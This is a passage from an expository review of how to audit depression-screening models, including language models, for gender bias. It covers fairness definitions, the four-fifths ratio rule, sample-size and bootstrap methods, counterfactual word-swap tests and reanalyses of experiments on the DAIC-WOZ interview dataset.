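With the same cut-off for both sexes, the test meets equalised odds, but 17% of flagged women are depressed, compared with 11% of flagged men. Using the World Health Organization's newer figures, reported by Business Standard, these shares would be 20% and 14%. Raising the men's cut-off until flagged men were as likely to be depressed as flagged women would make the test miss 41% of depressed men instead of 23%.

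A calibrated score does not resolve the conflict. The score must reflect the lower rate of depression in men, so a man must sound more depressed than a woman before the model flags him, as in the earlier calculation with known gender. The model finds 64% of the depressed women but half of the depressed men. Precision is also unequal. Chouldechova notes that a well-calibrated score can have unequal precision at a given threshold because the two groups' scores are spread differently above it.

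The argument became public through COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company, Northpointe, replied that the score had equal precision for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova showed that, given this difference, a score with equal precision must have unequal error rates.

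Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general version that needs no threshold. In screening terms, their three conditions are that the score is calibrated in both groups, that depressed people have the same average score in both groups, and that people without depression do too. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups. They also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if the data come close to one of those two cases. Their result applies to human judgment as well as software.

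A test set with equal depression rates for women and men does not show this gap in precision. In the DAIC-WOZ test set, 29% of the women and 30% of the men are depressed, so a model with the same error rates for both would have a precision of 58% for women and 59% for men. In the general population, the same model's precision would be 17% for women and 11% for men.

### Which errors to put first

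Since no imperfect model can meet every definition, an auditor has to choose. In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) chose equal opportunity for a tool meant for primary care. They reasoned that someone the tool wrongly flags still sees a clinician, who can draw on other symptoms and correct the mistake, whereas someone it misses may go untreated and get worse. The clinicians on their project agreed that the priority was to identify people at risk equally well in every group.

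That argument is good where a positive result leads to a conversation with someone who has time for it, but weaker where time is short. Per 1,000 men, the test with a single cut-off flags 27 who are depressed and 222 who are not. A clinic with a fixed number of appointments would give most of them to men without depression, and some depressed people would wait longer or give up, so false alarms can lead to missed cases. The argument also depends on what happens to flagged people. Chouldechova distinguishes uses of a risk score where a high score leads to a penalty from those where it leads to help. If an employer or a life insurer used a depression score against people, a false alarm would be the worse error, and equal opportunity would be the wrong condition to check.

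A model can also satisfy equal opportunity while working worse for one group. Suppose the voice cue is as good as before in women but much weaker in men, with a distance of 0.83, the value that the German clinic study implies. To match the 77% sensitivity it has in women, the model would have to flag 47% of men without depression, compared with 23% of women without depression. Another way to equalize sensitivity is to make the model worse for the group it serves better, which helps neither group.

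Checking equalised odds guards against the first problem, provided the auditor looks at sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately. Dang and colleagues combine them into one number, the average odds difference, which adds the two rates for each group and then compares the groups. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% for women, and 70% and 30% for men. Each pair adds up to 100%, so the average odds difference is zero, although the model is worse for men on both measures.

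Whichever definition an auditor chooses, a gap in sensitivity is a reason to investigate, but the auditor cannot tell from the error rates alone whether the cause is how the sample was recruited, the voices or the labels. Hardt and colleagues call their fairness conditions "oblivious", meaning that an auditor can check them using only the predictions, the labels and group membership. They prove that such checks cannot always distinguish situations with different causes, even when people would judge the fairness of those situations differently.

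### The 0.8-to-1.2 rule

Many studies report these comparisons as ratios. For four of the definitions above, Cheong and colleagues divide the minority gender's rate by the other gender's and treat any ratio from 0.80 to 1.20 as acceptably fair. Cho recommends the same range.

Whether a model passes a ratio test can depend on whether one compares the people it finds or the people it misses. If a model finds 95% of depressed women and 90% of depressed men, the ratio of men's to women's detection rates is 0.95, a comfortable pass. But the same model misses 5% of depressed women and 10% of depressed men. A depressed man is therefore twice as likely to be missed, and the ratio of miss rates, 2.0, would fail badly.

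The result can also depend on which gender goes on top. Sensitivities of 65% and 80% give 0.81, which passes, or 1.23, which fails. This is a practical problem in the study by Cheong and colleagues, because men are the minority in two of their datasets and women in the third. Accuracy ratios are lenient in another way. With equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people, guessing is right half the time, so a model with 60% accuracy for women and 75% for men is barely better than a coin for women, and yet its ratio is exactly 0.80. (Cho's own example is confusing. The accuracies, 71.31% for women and 87.16% for men in a study of phone data, give 0.82, which is inside the range, but Cho reports a ratio of 0.68, which may come from a different measure.)

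Statistical parity has the reverse problem. At the 2013 rates, a perfect test would fail, with a ratio of 0.60. The mediocre test in the first rows of the table passes because it flags 25% of men and 26% of women. Those rates are close because nearly all its flags are false alarms.

The figure of 0.8 comes from US employment law. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines on hiring tests that include the "four-fifths rule" (EEOC, 2024). Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule compares the share of applicants selected from each group, so it corresponds to statistical parity. It has no upper limit of 1.2 because the comparison is always with the highest rate. It is also only a rule of thumb. A smaller difference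 may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers.

Hardt and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Feldman and others with turning the four-fifths rule into a formula for classifiers, which still compared selection rates. Researchers later applied the same bounds to sensitivity and accuracy, and Cheong and colleagues took them from an earlier study of mental health prediction. The original rule gives no basis for deciding how many missed cases of an illness are tolerable. Later uses also dropped its caveats about small numbers, which would matter a great deal in depression research.

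The rule is also losing legal support in employment. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, declared the guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they penalize employers for unequal effects alone and so push them towards decisions based on race. The commission has moved to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, and the National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The ratio was already a poor measure for medical tests before this dispute over employers' obligations to applicants.

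Differences in percentage points are easier to interpret, and the best option is to count how many people the model misses out of 100 depressed women and out of 100 depressed men.

### How many people an audit needs

The validation set of DAIC-WOZ has five depressed men. If a model finds three of them, its measured sensitivity for men is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) from about 15% to 95%. If the true sensitivity were 15%, the model would find three or more of the five only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 95%, it would find three or fewer about as rarely. The 60% estimate is therefore very imprecise, and finding one more or one fewer man would change it by 20 points.

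The test part has seven depressed people of each gender, which is little better. Finding five of seven gives an interval from 29% to 96%. Even if a model found all seven women and only three of the seven men, a gap of 57 points, a standard test for small samples (Fisher's exact test) would give a p-value of 0.07. If the model were equally good at finding both, a gap at least that large would still turn up about 7% of the time, so the gap is not significant by the usual limit of 5%. Failing to find a significant difference in a set this small is therefore no evidence of fairness.

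The number of people needed follows from a formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between sensitivities s₁ and s₂, at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about this many depressed people of each gender:

n = 7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. For sensitivities of 80% and 70%, the formula gives about 290 depressed people of each gender. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller gaps require many more people. Detecting a gap between 80% and 75% takes about 1,090 of each gender, and a gap between 90% and 70% takes about 60. The whole of DAIC-WOZ has 31 depressed women and 26 depressed men.

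Depressed people are a small minority in an ordinary population. At 2013 rates of depression, an auditor would have to test about 5,000 women and 8,300 men to include 290 depressed people of each gender. Recruiting depressed people directly is much cheaper. If the recruits resemble the people the tool will be used on, this doesn't change sensitivity or the false-alarm rate, but precision and calibration need to be recalculated for the real prevalence.

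The German clinic study has far more data than most, but its sample is still only medium-sized. Sensitivity was 6 points higher for women, with a rough 95% interval from 9 points higher for men to 21 points higher for women. The false-alarm rate was 11 points higher for women, with an interval of 1 to 21 points. The study therefore provides some evidence that the system raises more false alarms among women, but almost none about whether it misses depression more often in women or men.

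Even those intervals are too narrow, because they treat every recording as a different person, and 267 people made the 550 recordings. Two recordings of the same man carry less information than recordings of two men. If each person contributes m recordings and the results for one person's recordings have a correlation of ρ, then n recordings are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With two recordings each and a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the false-alarm gap widens enough to include zero. In Depresjon, the movement dataset, the problem is far worse. It has 160 days of data from depressed men, but they come from 13 men, and with the same correlation those days are worth about 24 independent observations.

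### Repeated runs are not more people

Training a neural network involves chance, such as in its starting values and the order of the examples, so researchers often train the same model several times and average the results. Cheong and colleagues averaged three runs on the video diaries in D-Vlog, all tested on the same videos. Averaging is sensible because it keeps a lucky run from being mistaken for a good method. But it is a mistake to then run a significance test on the repeated results as though each run were a new sample.

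Suppose a researcher trains a model ten times and tests it each time on the same seven depressed women and seven depressed men. It finds five of the women in half of the runs and six in the other half, and four of the men in half of the runs and five in the rest. A t-test on the ten pairs of results, which compares the average gap with the variation between runs, gives a p-value of about 0.0005. Despite this low p-value, the average gap is only one person. If the model were equally good at finding depressed women and men, samples of seven would still differ by at least one person about three times in four.

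The t-test shows only that this model, trained again, would probably find fewer of these seven men than of these seven women. The researcher can't conclude from this that the model misses more men in general, because one of the seven might have a cheerful voice that misleads it every time. Another hundred runs would make the p-value smaller but provide no more evidence about other men. Splitting the same dataset at random many times has a similar flaw, because the same people reappear in the test sets and the results are not independent.

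The remedy is to calculate the uncertainty over people, commonly with the bootstrap. The auditor draws a new sample of people from the test set at random and with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. Each person's recordings stay together. The auditor recalculates the gap between women and men, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. With seven people of each gender, the interval is crude, but it will be wide, reflecting the small sample.

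### Changing only the gendered words

Auditors can use a *counterfactual* test to check a text-based system for gender bias without needing hundreds of depressed people. They take a real text, change only the words that reveal gender, and compare the system's output for the two versions.

Cho describes a test by Rickman that used 617 real records from long-term care. Rickman changed the pronouns and other gendered terms, left every clinical fact as it was, and had the same language model summarize both versions with the same instructions. Summaries from Google's Gemma used objective language about cognitive decline and fracture risk when the record was about a man, but described the same facts in softer terms of emotional sensitivity and anxiety when it was about a woman. Meta's Llama 3 did not show this gap. Cho concludes that the bias comes from one model's training choices and that choosing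 a model is a clinical decision. Comparing two models shows that the bias is avoidable, but not which choices cause it.

The design is strong because each record serves as its own control. The women in a dataset may be older or more ill than the men, but this does not affect the comparison if the texts are otherwise identical. Language models often produce different text from the same input, so the auditor must also compare repeated outputs for the same version or switch off the randomness.

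Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, took 1,000 captions describing people in photographs and produced two more versions of each, one with the gender swapped and one neutral ("this person" instead of "he"). Six language models then chose from 26 emotions for each caption. The neutral version can indicate whether the male or the female wording shifts the output. Of the 155 comparisons between women and men that the researchers could calculate, four were significant at the 5% level, compared with about eight expected by chance.

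That is weaker evidence of bias than the paper's framing suggests, but the statistical test was also insensitive, because it compared only the total number of times a model chose each emotion for women and for men. If swapping the gender added "sadness" to 50 captions and removed it from 50 others, the totals would match and the test would find no difference. Comparing each caption with its gender-swapped version would detect these changes.

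A model can pass a counterfactual test and still perform poorly for one gender. In the earlier example with two signs of depression, the model trained mostly on men missed nearly half of the depressed women, even though it did not use gender and swapping the gendered words could not change its output. A model that used the sign specific to each gender would work equally well for both, but it would fail the test because gender changes its output.

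The method also works only if gender can be separated from everything else in the data. Swapping "he" and "she" does not change what the person talked about or how, and it makes some records nonsensical, such as one that mentions a pregnancy. Separating gender is even harder in speech, because raising the pitch of a man's recording does not produce the recording a woman in his situation would have made, and it alters one of the cues for depression. A difference between two outputs also does not show which one is right. Rickman's test covered summaries of care records, not the detection of depression, so it is relevant to screening mainly where a screening model reads clinical notes or a language model's summary of them.

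### Carrying out an audit

Before running the model, a careful auditor decides which errors matter most for the intended use and how large a gap between genders would be worth acting on, then works out how many depressed people of each gender are needed to detect a gap of that size. An auditor who defines disparity after seeing the results may be tempted to choose a definition the model passes.

The next step is to split the data by person, so that no one's recordings are in both the training and the test data. Otherwise, the model can learn to recognize a person instead of their depression, which inflates the results. For the movement data, Cheong and colleagues trained on everyone except one person, tested on that person, and repeated this for each person. This uses small datasets efficiently, but the results for depressed men still come from only 13 people.

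The auditor then makes a small table of the number of women and men, depressed and not depressed, in the training data and in the test data. The table should count people as well as recordings. These counts reveal most of the imbalances described earlier. Many published claims about fairness become much less impressive once the reader knows how many depressed men were in the test set.

The auditor should next set the threshold on separate validation data, because choosing it on the test data makes the model look better than it is. The same threshold must apply to women and men unless the product itself uses two. For each gender, the auditor should then report sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, with a confidence interval for each. The gap between women and men needs its own interval, because it may be real even if the intervals for women and men overlap. The auditor should repeat this at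 several thresholds, since clinics will not all choose the same one, and a gap that is small at one threshold can be large at another.

To check calibration, the auditor sorts people into bands by score (0% to 10%, 10% to 20% and so on) and plots the share of each band who are actually depressed, with a separate line for each gender. If the men's line is above the women's, a given score understates men's risk relative to women's. If the test set has a much higher share of depressed people than the population, the scores will look too low for everyone, so the auditor has to correct for the real prevalence before reading the curves.

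Gender disparities can also depend on age, ethnicity, language and income. A model may work equally well for women and men overall but poorly for older men. Each further division makes the groups smaller, however. Two genders and four age bands make eight groups, and at 290 depressed people per group, an audit would need 2,320 to detect a 10-point gap between any two groups. More groups also mean more comparisons, and twenty independent comparisons on a model with no real gaps have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Few projects can recruit enough people, but those that cannot should still report results for the small groups, with their wide intervals, and treat any difference as something to check in new data.

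Records without a gender should have their own row. Dropping them can bias the result, and guessing gender from the voice will be wrong most often for people with unusual voices, for whom the model may also work worst. It is better to calculate how much these records could change the result. Suppose a model finds 70 of 100 depressed men, and the gender of another 20 depressed people is unknown. If all 20 were men, the sensitivity for men could range from 58%, if the model found none of them, to 75%, if it found them all.

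According to Cho, non-binary and transgender people are at higher risk of poor mental health and often cannot register correctly on platforms that offer only two gender options. Most datasets will include too few of them to estimate a rate reliably. The auditor can still publish the counts so that others can pool them across studies, and should not merge these people into one of the two larger groups.

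Guidance for developers is starting to cover some of this. Cho's September 2026 review, which draws on the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large AI models in health, has a seven-step checklist that runs from the make-up of the training data to monitoring for bias after release. One step is to report accuracy for each gender, with a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. A developer could complete that step with a model that misses twice as many depressed men as women, and with only five depressed men in the test set. Cho's proposals for regulators are more demanding: a minimum number of participants of each sex, a comparison of effects between the sexes in the main trials, and reporting after release that triggers action when a gap passes a set limit. Cho gives no figure for the minimum or the limit.

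## Experiments on recorded interviews

The one-cue calculation predicts that a model trained on DAIC-WOZ will flag women more readily than men if it can infer a speaker's gender. Several research groups have trained models on these interviews and compared the errors for women and men, and most of their results fit the prediction. However, nearly all the results come from the same few dozen depressed people, and papers report different counts of them.

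### The making of DAIC-WOZ

The Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California (USC ICT) recorded the interviews while trying to build a computer program that could interview people and notice signs of mental illness. The interviews are part of a larger collection on depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, which Gratch, Artstein and colleagues (2014) introduced in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews*. Participants wore a head-mounted microphone while they talked to Ellie. Interviews lasted 16 minutes on average, according to the download page, USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Database*. The institute silenced passages that could identify a speaker, and it releases measurements of the face instead of the video.

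Because a person controlled Ellie, the questions may depend on how the participant seemed, which is a problem when the interviews are used to train software. Estevez, Ortega and Miguel (2026), in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, cite evidence that models pick up on these targeted questions, which raises their scores without teaching them anything about how depressed people talk.

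*AVEC 2016* (Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues, 2016) describes the research competition that divided the interviews into 107 for training, 35 for validation and 47 for testing. The competition ranked entrants by the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed classes. Later papers often report this average as the overall F1.

Papers give different totals for the depressed participants. Bailey and Plumbley count 57 of 189 participants. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, count 42 of 186, after leaving out three people with no recorded gender. *Toward Knowledge-Driven Speech-Based Models of Depression* (2022) counts 42 of 142, because it had no labels for the test interviews.

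The dataset's guide, USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, explains part of this. It uses the usual PHQ-8 cut-off. The training and validation files contain the scores and labels, but the test file lists only participant numbers and gender. These files therefore show 42 or 43 depressed people, but not how many of the other 47 participants are depressed. The count probably varies by one because of participant 409, whose yes/no label is a known error according to *DAIC-WOZ preprocessing*, the documentation of a software project. Hu and colleagues report 14 depressed people in the test set, which added to 43 makes 57.

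The figure of 42 in 186 would make sense if Junias and colleagues had counted the unlabeled test participants as not depressed. They list 62 women and 82 men without depression. The training and validation sets account for 40 of those women and 60 of the men, if participant 409 counts as not depressed. The remaining 22 women and 22 men match the test set after the three exclusions. But the paper does not explain how the test interviews were labeled, and it thanks one of the dataset's creators for extra data, so the discrepancy is not a confirmed error.

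The competition's own results imply fewer depressed people than later papers count. Valstar and colleagues report that their audio system found 85.7% of the depressed people in the validation set with a precision of 31.6%. Those rates, and the others in the same table, are possible only if 7 of the 35 people are depressed, whereas later papers count 12. The same arithmetic gives 9 depressed people in the test set instead of 14. The labels may have changed after 2016. Either way, scores from the competition and from later papers may not refer to the same task.

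### Balancing the training recordings

Bailey and Plumbley rebuilt DepAudioNet, a neural network that had done well in the competition using sound alone. Its input is a mel-spectrogram, a picture of sound energy that they suspected reveals gender. They also built versions that take the raw sound wave, with either one or two layers of filters. They trained each of the three designs on two schedules, which made six models.

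DepAudioNet already corrects for class imbalance by keeping all 31 depressed speakers in the training set and drawing 31 of the 76 others at random. But the draw ignores gender, so on average it yields 17 depressed women with 11 other women, and 14 depressed men with 20 other men. About 61% of the women and 41% of the men in the sample are then depressed. Bailey and Plumbley trained every model a second time on 14 recordings from each of the four groups, because there are only 14 depressed men. This reduced the training data only from 62 recordings to 56, so the main change was in the proportions of the four groups.

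After balancing, the overall F1 of the spectrogram model fell from .627 to .539 with one schedule and from .634 to .549 with the other. The raw-audio models changed less. Those with one filter layer improved slightly (.604 to .609 and .619 to .641), and those with two got slightly worse (.648 to .617 and .658 to .630). F1 for depressed women fell in all six models, while F1 for depressed men rose in five.

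F1 scores are hard to picture, but the two scores for each gender are enough to estimate how many people each model flagged, because the validation set is known to contain 7 depressed and 12 other women, and 5 depressed and 11 other men. The table gives these estimates for two of the models, both with the slower schedule. Added together, the counts reproduce the reported overall F1 to within .01.

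| Model | Training data | Depressed women found (of 7) | False alarms, women (of 12) | Depressed men found (of 5) | False alarms, men (of 11) | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | original | 5.7 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | .634 |
| Spectrogram | balanced | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | .549 |
| Raw audio, two layers | original | 4.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | .658 |
| Raw audio, two layers | balanced | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | .630 |

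Before balancing, the spectrogram model flagged 56% of the women and 16% of the men, in a set where 37% of the women and 31% of the men are depressed. After balancing, it flagged 34% of the women and 30% of the men. This is strong evidence that the model had learned to treat a woman's voice as a sign of depression. The raw-audio model showed a similar pattern. It found fewer than one of the five depressed men before balancing and nearly four afterwards, but it also raised about four more false alarms among men. Its F1 for depressed men rose from .267 to .598.

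Bailey and Plumbley instead base their argument on the fall in overall F1. If a model uses only signs of depression, balancing the training data so that depression is equally common in both genders should not lower its score much. If it also uses gender, balancing removes a cue that still works on the validation set, where more women than men are depressed. A fall would suggest that the earlier score depended partly on gender, and Bailey and Plumbley conclude that studies using the unaltered data can overreport performance.

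Gender alone does little better than chance on this validation set, though. Flagging every woman and no man would give an overall F1 of about .51, compared with about .49 for tossing a coin. Losing a cue that adds .02 cannot by itself explain a fall of .085. Gender also cannot help a model tell depressed women from other women, which is where the spectrogram model lost most. Before balancing, it flagged 81% of the depressed women and 42% of the other women, a difference of 39 points that fell to 14 after balancing.

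Something besides gender must have changed, and chance is the obvious candidate. The fall from .634 to .549 amounts to finding two fewer of the 12 depressed people, with the same number of false alarms. Bailey and Plumbley had also used these 35 interviews to choose the training schedule, which may have favored the original mix. Raw audio may be more robust to gender bias than the spectrogram, as they suggest, but the raw-audio models' results also changed by only an interview or two. All six models were tested on the same five depressed men, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six separate experiments.

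### Pitch as a sign of both gender and depression

Yang and colleagues examined which features of the voice cause the gender bias. They split the 107 training interviews into 16,906 utterances and measured 88 standard features of each, covering pitch, loudness, timing and the distribution of energy across frequencies. A small neural network scored each utterance, and each person's highest score determined their result.

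With all 88 features, balanced accuracy was 53% for women and 50% for men, where 50% is chance. The network flagged one of the 44 women and one of the 63 men. It looked fair because it missed almost everyone in both groups, and Yang and colleagues write that this version shows no bias but is not useful.

They then ranked the features by how well each indicates depression, and again by how well each indicates gender. Eleven of the 20 features most indicative of depression also differed significantly between women and men. The top five features for depression, four measures of pitch and one of the width of a vocal resonance, were all among the 20 most indicative of gender.

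In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, on public speaking, women's voices were about ten semitones higher than men's. Women make up 55% of the depressed speakers in the 107 interviews and 36% of the others. Even if depression had no effect on pitch, the depressed group would average almost two semitones higher because a larger share of it is women. A ranking that pools all speakers would then list pitch as a sign of depression when it was only a proxy for gender. Comparing depressed women with other women, and depressed men with other men, would show whether any of the difference is related to depression.

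Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. Removing between 5 and 60 of the most gendered features raised balanced accuracy somewhat, but the network still flagged hardly anyone. The other remedy was *adversarial* training, in which another network compresses the features into a smaller set of numbers. One branch predicts depression from these numbers, and another predicts gender. Training adjusts the compression to help the depression branch and hinder the gender branch, so in principle the numbers keep the information relevant to depression and lose the information about gender.

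In the best version, which started from the ten features most indicative of depression, balanced accuracy was 65% for women and 63% for men. It found about half of the depressed people of each gender, with sensitivities 2 points apart. The reported significance tests imply that this version flagged 14 of the 44 women and 20 of the 63 men, or 32% of each. So the transformation came very close to statistical parity, in a sample where 39% of the women and 22% of the men are depressed.

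Yang and colleagues see the extra flags among men as a fault because the model no longer preserves a real difference between the groups. But when a condition is uncommon, an imperfect screening test usually flags more people than have it. For instance, a test with a sensitivity of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 23% would flag 35% of these men, even if both rates were the same for women.

Some of the other versions performed badly. With the ten most gendered features removed and the same adversarial step, the network flagged 49 of the 63 men, although only 14 of the 63 are depressed. Yang and colleagues tried 13 such versions and picked the best on the same 107 people, so the chosen version would probably do worse on new speakers.

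Hu and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave the model the speaker's gender openly in order to subtract its influence. They train two networks together. One sees only gender and produces a score G. The other sees gender and the voice and produces a score F. The combined prediction is log σ(G + F), where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the final decision they subtract the prediction the model would make for that gender with no voice to go on, in which a learned constant ε replaces F:

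final score = log σ(G + F) − log σ(G + ε)

When both sums are strongly negative, log σ(x) is almost equal to x, so G cancels out, leaving F − ε. Otherwise, G cancels only in part. The subtraction also cannot remove any gender information that the second network has encoded in F, and that network takes both gender and voice as inputs. Hu and colleagues report less gender bias and better detection with this method than with cutting the training data to 19 recordings per group or blending recordings to create artificial ones. Their test set has seven depressed people of each gender, too few to rank the three methods with any confidence.

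### Transcripts and language models

The gender gap remains when models use only the interview transcripts, without sound. Junias and colleagues compared two kinds of model on these transcripts. Mental-RoBERTa is a language model that its developers trained further on text about mental health. Junias and colleagues fine-tuned it on the interviews, fed it overlapping windows of 300 words and combined the predictions for each person by voting. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, had no such training. Its prompt contained one, three or five labeled interviews, followed by the one to judge.

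The table shows some of their results. They do not report false-alarm rates, so the rates in the table are approximate and calculated from balanced accuracy and sensitivity. The last column is a score they call "equalised odds", on which 1 is perfectly fair.

| Model and setting | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men | False alarms, women | False alarms, men | "Equalised odds" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
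| Mental-RoBERTa, original data | 53% | 39% | 8% | 5% | 0.86 |
| Mental-RoBERTa, balanced data, worst-group loss | 82% | 73% | 35% | 32% | 0.92 |
| Mental-RoBERTa, balanced data, fairness penalty | 81% | 77% | 63% | 65% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one example, plain prompt | 81% | 74% | 23% | 36% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini, three examples, fairness prompt | 76% | 76% | 22% | 38% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini, five examples, fairness prompt | 87% | 88% | 49% | 58% | 0.99 |

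On the original data, Mental-RoBERTa missed 61% of the depressed men and 47% of the depressed women. The one-cue calculation predicts similar figures, 59% and 46%, if gender is known, the cue is as strong as before, and the depression rates are those that Junias and colleagues report (27% of women and 19% of men). It also predicts false-alarm rates of 4% for men and 8% for women. Transcripts can reveal gender, since people mention husbands, wives and pregnancies, so the model could plausibly be using it. The agreement may still be partly luck, because the 14-point gap between men and women amounts to fewer than three of the 19 depressed men.

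To correct the gap, Junias and colleagues cut the data to 19 people in each group and tried two changes to the *loss*, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The ordinary loss is an average over everyone. The first change replaces it with the *worst-group loss*, which counts only the group on which the model is currently doing worst. The second keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty proportional to the largest difference between any two groups' losses.

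When Junias and colleagues balanced the data and trained with the worst-group loss, sensitivity rose by 34 points for men and 29 for women, and the gap between them narrowed from 14 points to 8. Most of the rise probably comes from the balanced data. About 23% of the original participants are depressed, compared with half of the balanced set, and a model trained on the balanced set labels people as depressed much more readily. False alarms rose accordingly, from 5% to 32% among men. Because the data and the loss were changed together, their separate effects are unknown.

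The penalty brought the two sensitivities even closer, but the model then flagged almost two-thirds of the people without depression. Junias and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty to minimize the gap in sensitivity, without considering accuracy. They prefer the worst-group loss because it balances accuracy and fairness better.

Their fairness score is one minus the difference between the sensitivities for men and women, so it measures equal opportunity rather than equalised odds and does not count these false alarms. The clearest case is GPT-4o-mini with three examples and the fairness prompt, which had a perfect score of 1.00 but falsely flagged 38% of men and 22% of women without depression.

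With the plain prompt and one example, precision was 67% for women and 38% for men, so most of the men GPT-4o-mini flagged were not depressed according to the PHQ-8. About half of the gap arises because a smaller share of the men in the sample were depressed. If the model had made errors for men at the same rates as for women, its precision for men would have been about 53%. The rest comes from extra false alarms among men. The make-up of DAIC-WOZ would not lead one to expect these, since men in it are less often depressed than women and GPT-4o-mini had seen only one labeled interview from it. The model may be misreading how men talk, or the PHQ-8 may have missed depression in some of the flagged men.

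Precision, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate together also give the share of participants who are depressed. For GPT-4o-mini, the result is about 37% of women and 23% of men, which matches the 142 interviews with public labels (37% and 24%) but not the 186 that Junias and colleagues describe (27% and 19%). The figures for Mental-RoBERTa on the original data fit the 186. If the two models were judged on different people, the finding that GPT-4o-mini does better is less secure than it looks, especially if depressed test participants whom Mental-RoBERTa flagged were counted as healthy.

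Junias and colleagues also varied the instructions. One prompt listed signs of depression in language, such as frequent use of "I" and "me", negative emotion words and repetition. Another added an instruction to treat people equally regardless of gender, race and other characteristics and to avoid stereotypes. With one example, the gender gap in sensitivity was 7 points for the plain prompt, 5 with the list of signs and 3 with the fairness instruction. They write that the gap was statistically significant until they added that instruction, but their table gives p-values of 0.070 and 0.088 for the first two prompts, both above the usual limit of 0.05. The 4-point change amounts to less than one of the 19 depressed men. Balanced accuracy was still 7 to 10 points lower for men with all three prompts.

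Adding examples did not help much. With five examples, GPT-4o-mini flagged about half or more of the people without depression when given the guided prompts. GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, so these error rates are a poor guide to how accurately a language model could screen today. The paper is more useful as a warning about scoring, because a newer model could have the same hidden difference in false alarms.

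Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, studied language models on recordings in several languages. According to Junias and colleagues, performance differed by age, gender and language, and the models were generally more accurate in English, probably because they were trained on more English text. A gender gap measured on American interviews may therefore be larger, smaller or reversed for speakers of another language.

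### Interviews from the United States and China

In *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction*, Cameron, Cheong and colleagues (2024) compared E-DAIC, an extended version of DAIC-WOZ with 275 American participants, and CMDC, which has 78 Chinese participants. They trained seven standard types of model on sound, words, facial measurements and every combination of these.

The models did far better on the Chinese data. The type that performed best overall, a small neural network, was right for 93% of people from sound, 79% from words and 98% from the face. On the American data it was right for 69%, 70% and 61%. In statistical tests on the Chinese recordings, pitch, loudness and the distribution of energy across frequencies differed between depressed people and the others on every interview question tested. None of these features differed significantly in the American recordings.

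The tests also give some support to the idea that depression sounds different in women and men. In the Chinese data, the effect of depression on the distribution of energy depended on the speaker's gender for all ten questions, while its effect on pitch did so for only one or two. If depression does sound different in women and men, a model that ignored gender would lose useful information. The American data showed no such difference, but the tests there did not detect an effect of depression, so they could hardly have found a gender difference in it.

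The gender gaps are hard to interpret. The small neural network's accuracy differed between women and men by 0 to 10 percentage points on the Chinese data and by 2 to 6 on the American data. Using sound alone, it flagged Chinese women at 0.69 times the rate of Chinese men. Since it was right for 93% of people, that ratio may largely reflect a higher rate of depression among the men recruited rather than a property of the model.

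The ratios for the American data are close to 1, between 0.99 and 1.14, but this may not mean that the model is fair. An F1 of 0.80 with an accuracy of 69% is possible only if the model correctly placed about 62% of all participants in the class that the F1 describes. Only about a third of the participants are depressed, so that class must be the people without depression. If Cameron and colleagues calculated the gender ratio for the same class, it compares how many women and men the model cleared, and it can stay near 1 even if the model flags very different shares of women and men.

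Cameron and colleagues do not claim to know why the two countries differ. Clinicians had approved the 12 questions in the Chinese interviews, whereas the American conversations were more casual. A consistent set of questions may make depressed people easier to recognize. Depression may also be easier to observe in China than in the United States. Cameron and colleagues recommend that future studies record interviews in several countries with one protocol and report equal opportunity and equalised odds.

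### A larger test with simpler models

The 69% accuracy on the American data is a useful reference point because researchers have reported more than 90% for some systems on DAIC-WOZ. Estevez and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes such scores to *speaker leakage*, where recordings of the same person appear in both the training and the test data. They write that without leakage, complex networks do only slightly better than simple ones.

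For their own experiment, they combined the DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC interviews, kept a random fifth of the participants for testing and trained three simple kinds of model. Each model used 15 features of the voice, chosen by one of five methods, including random choice as a control. They also trained the models on the voice of Ellie, the interviewer, to check whether it reveals which participants are depressed. The best combination classified 82% of the test participants correctly.

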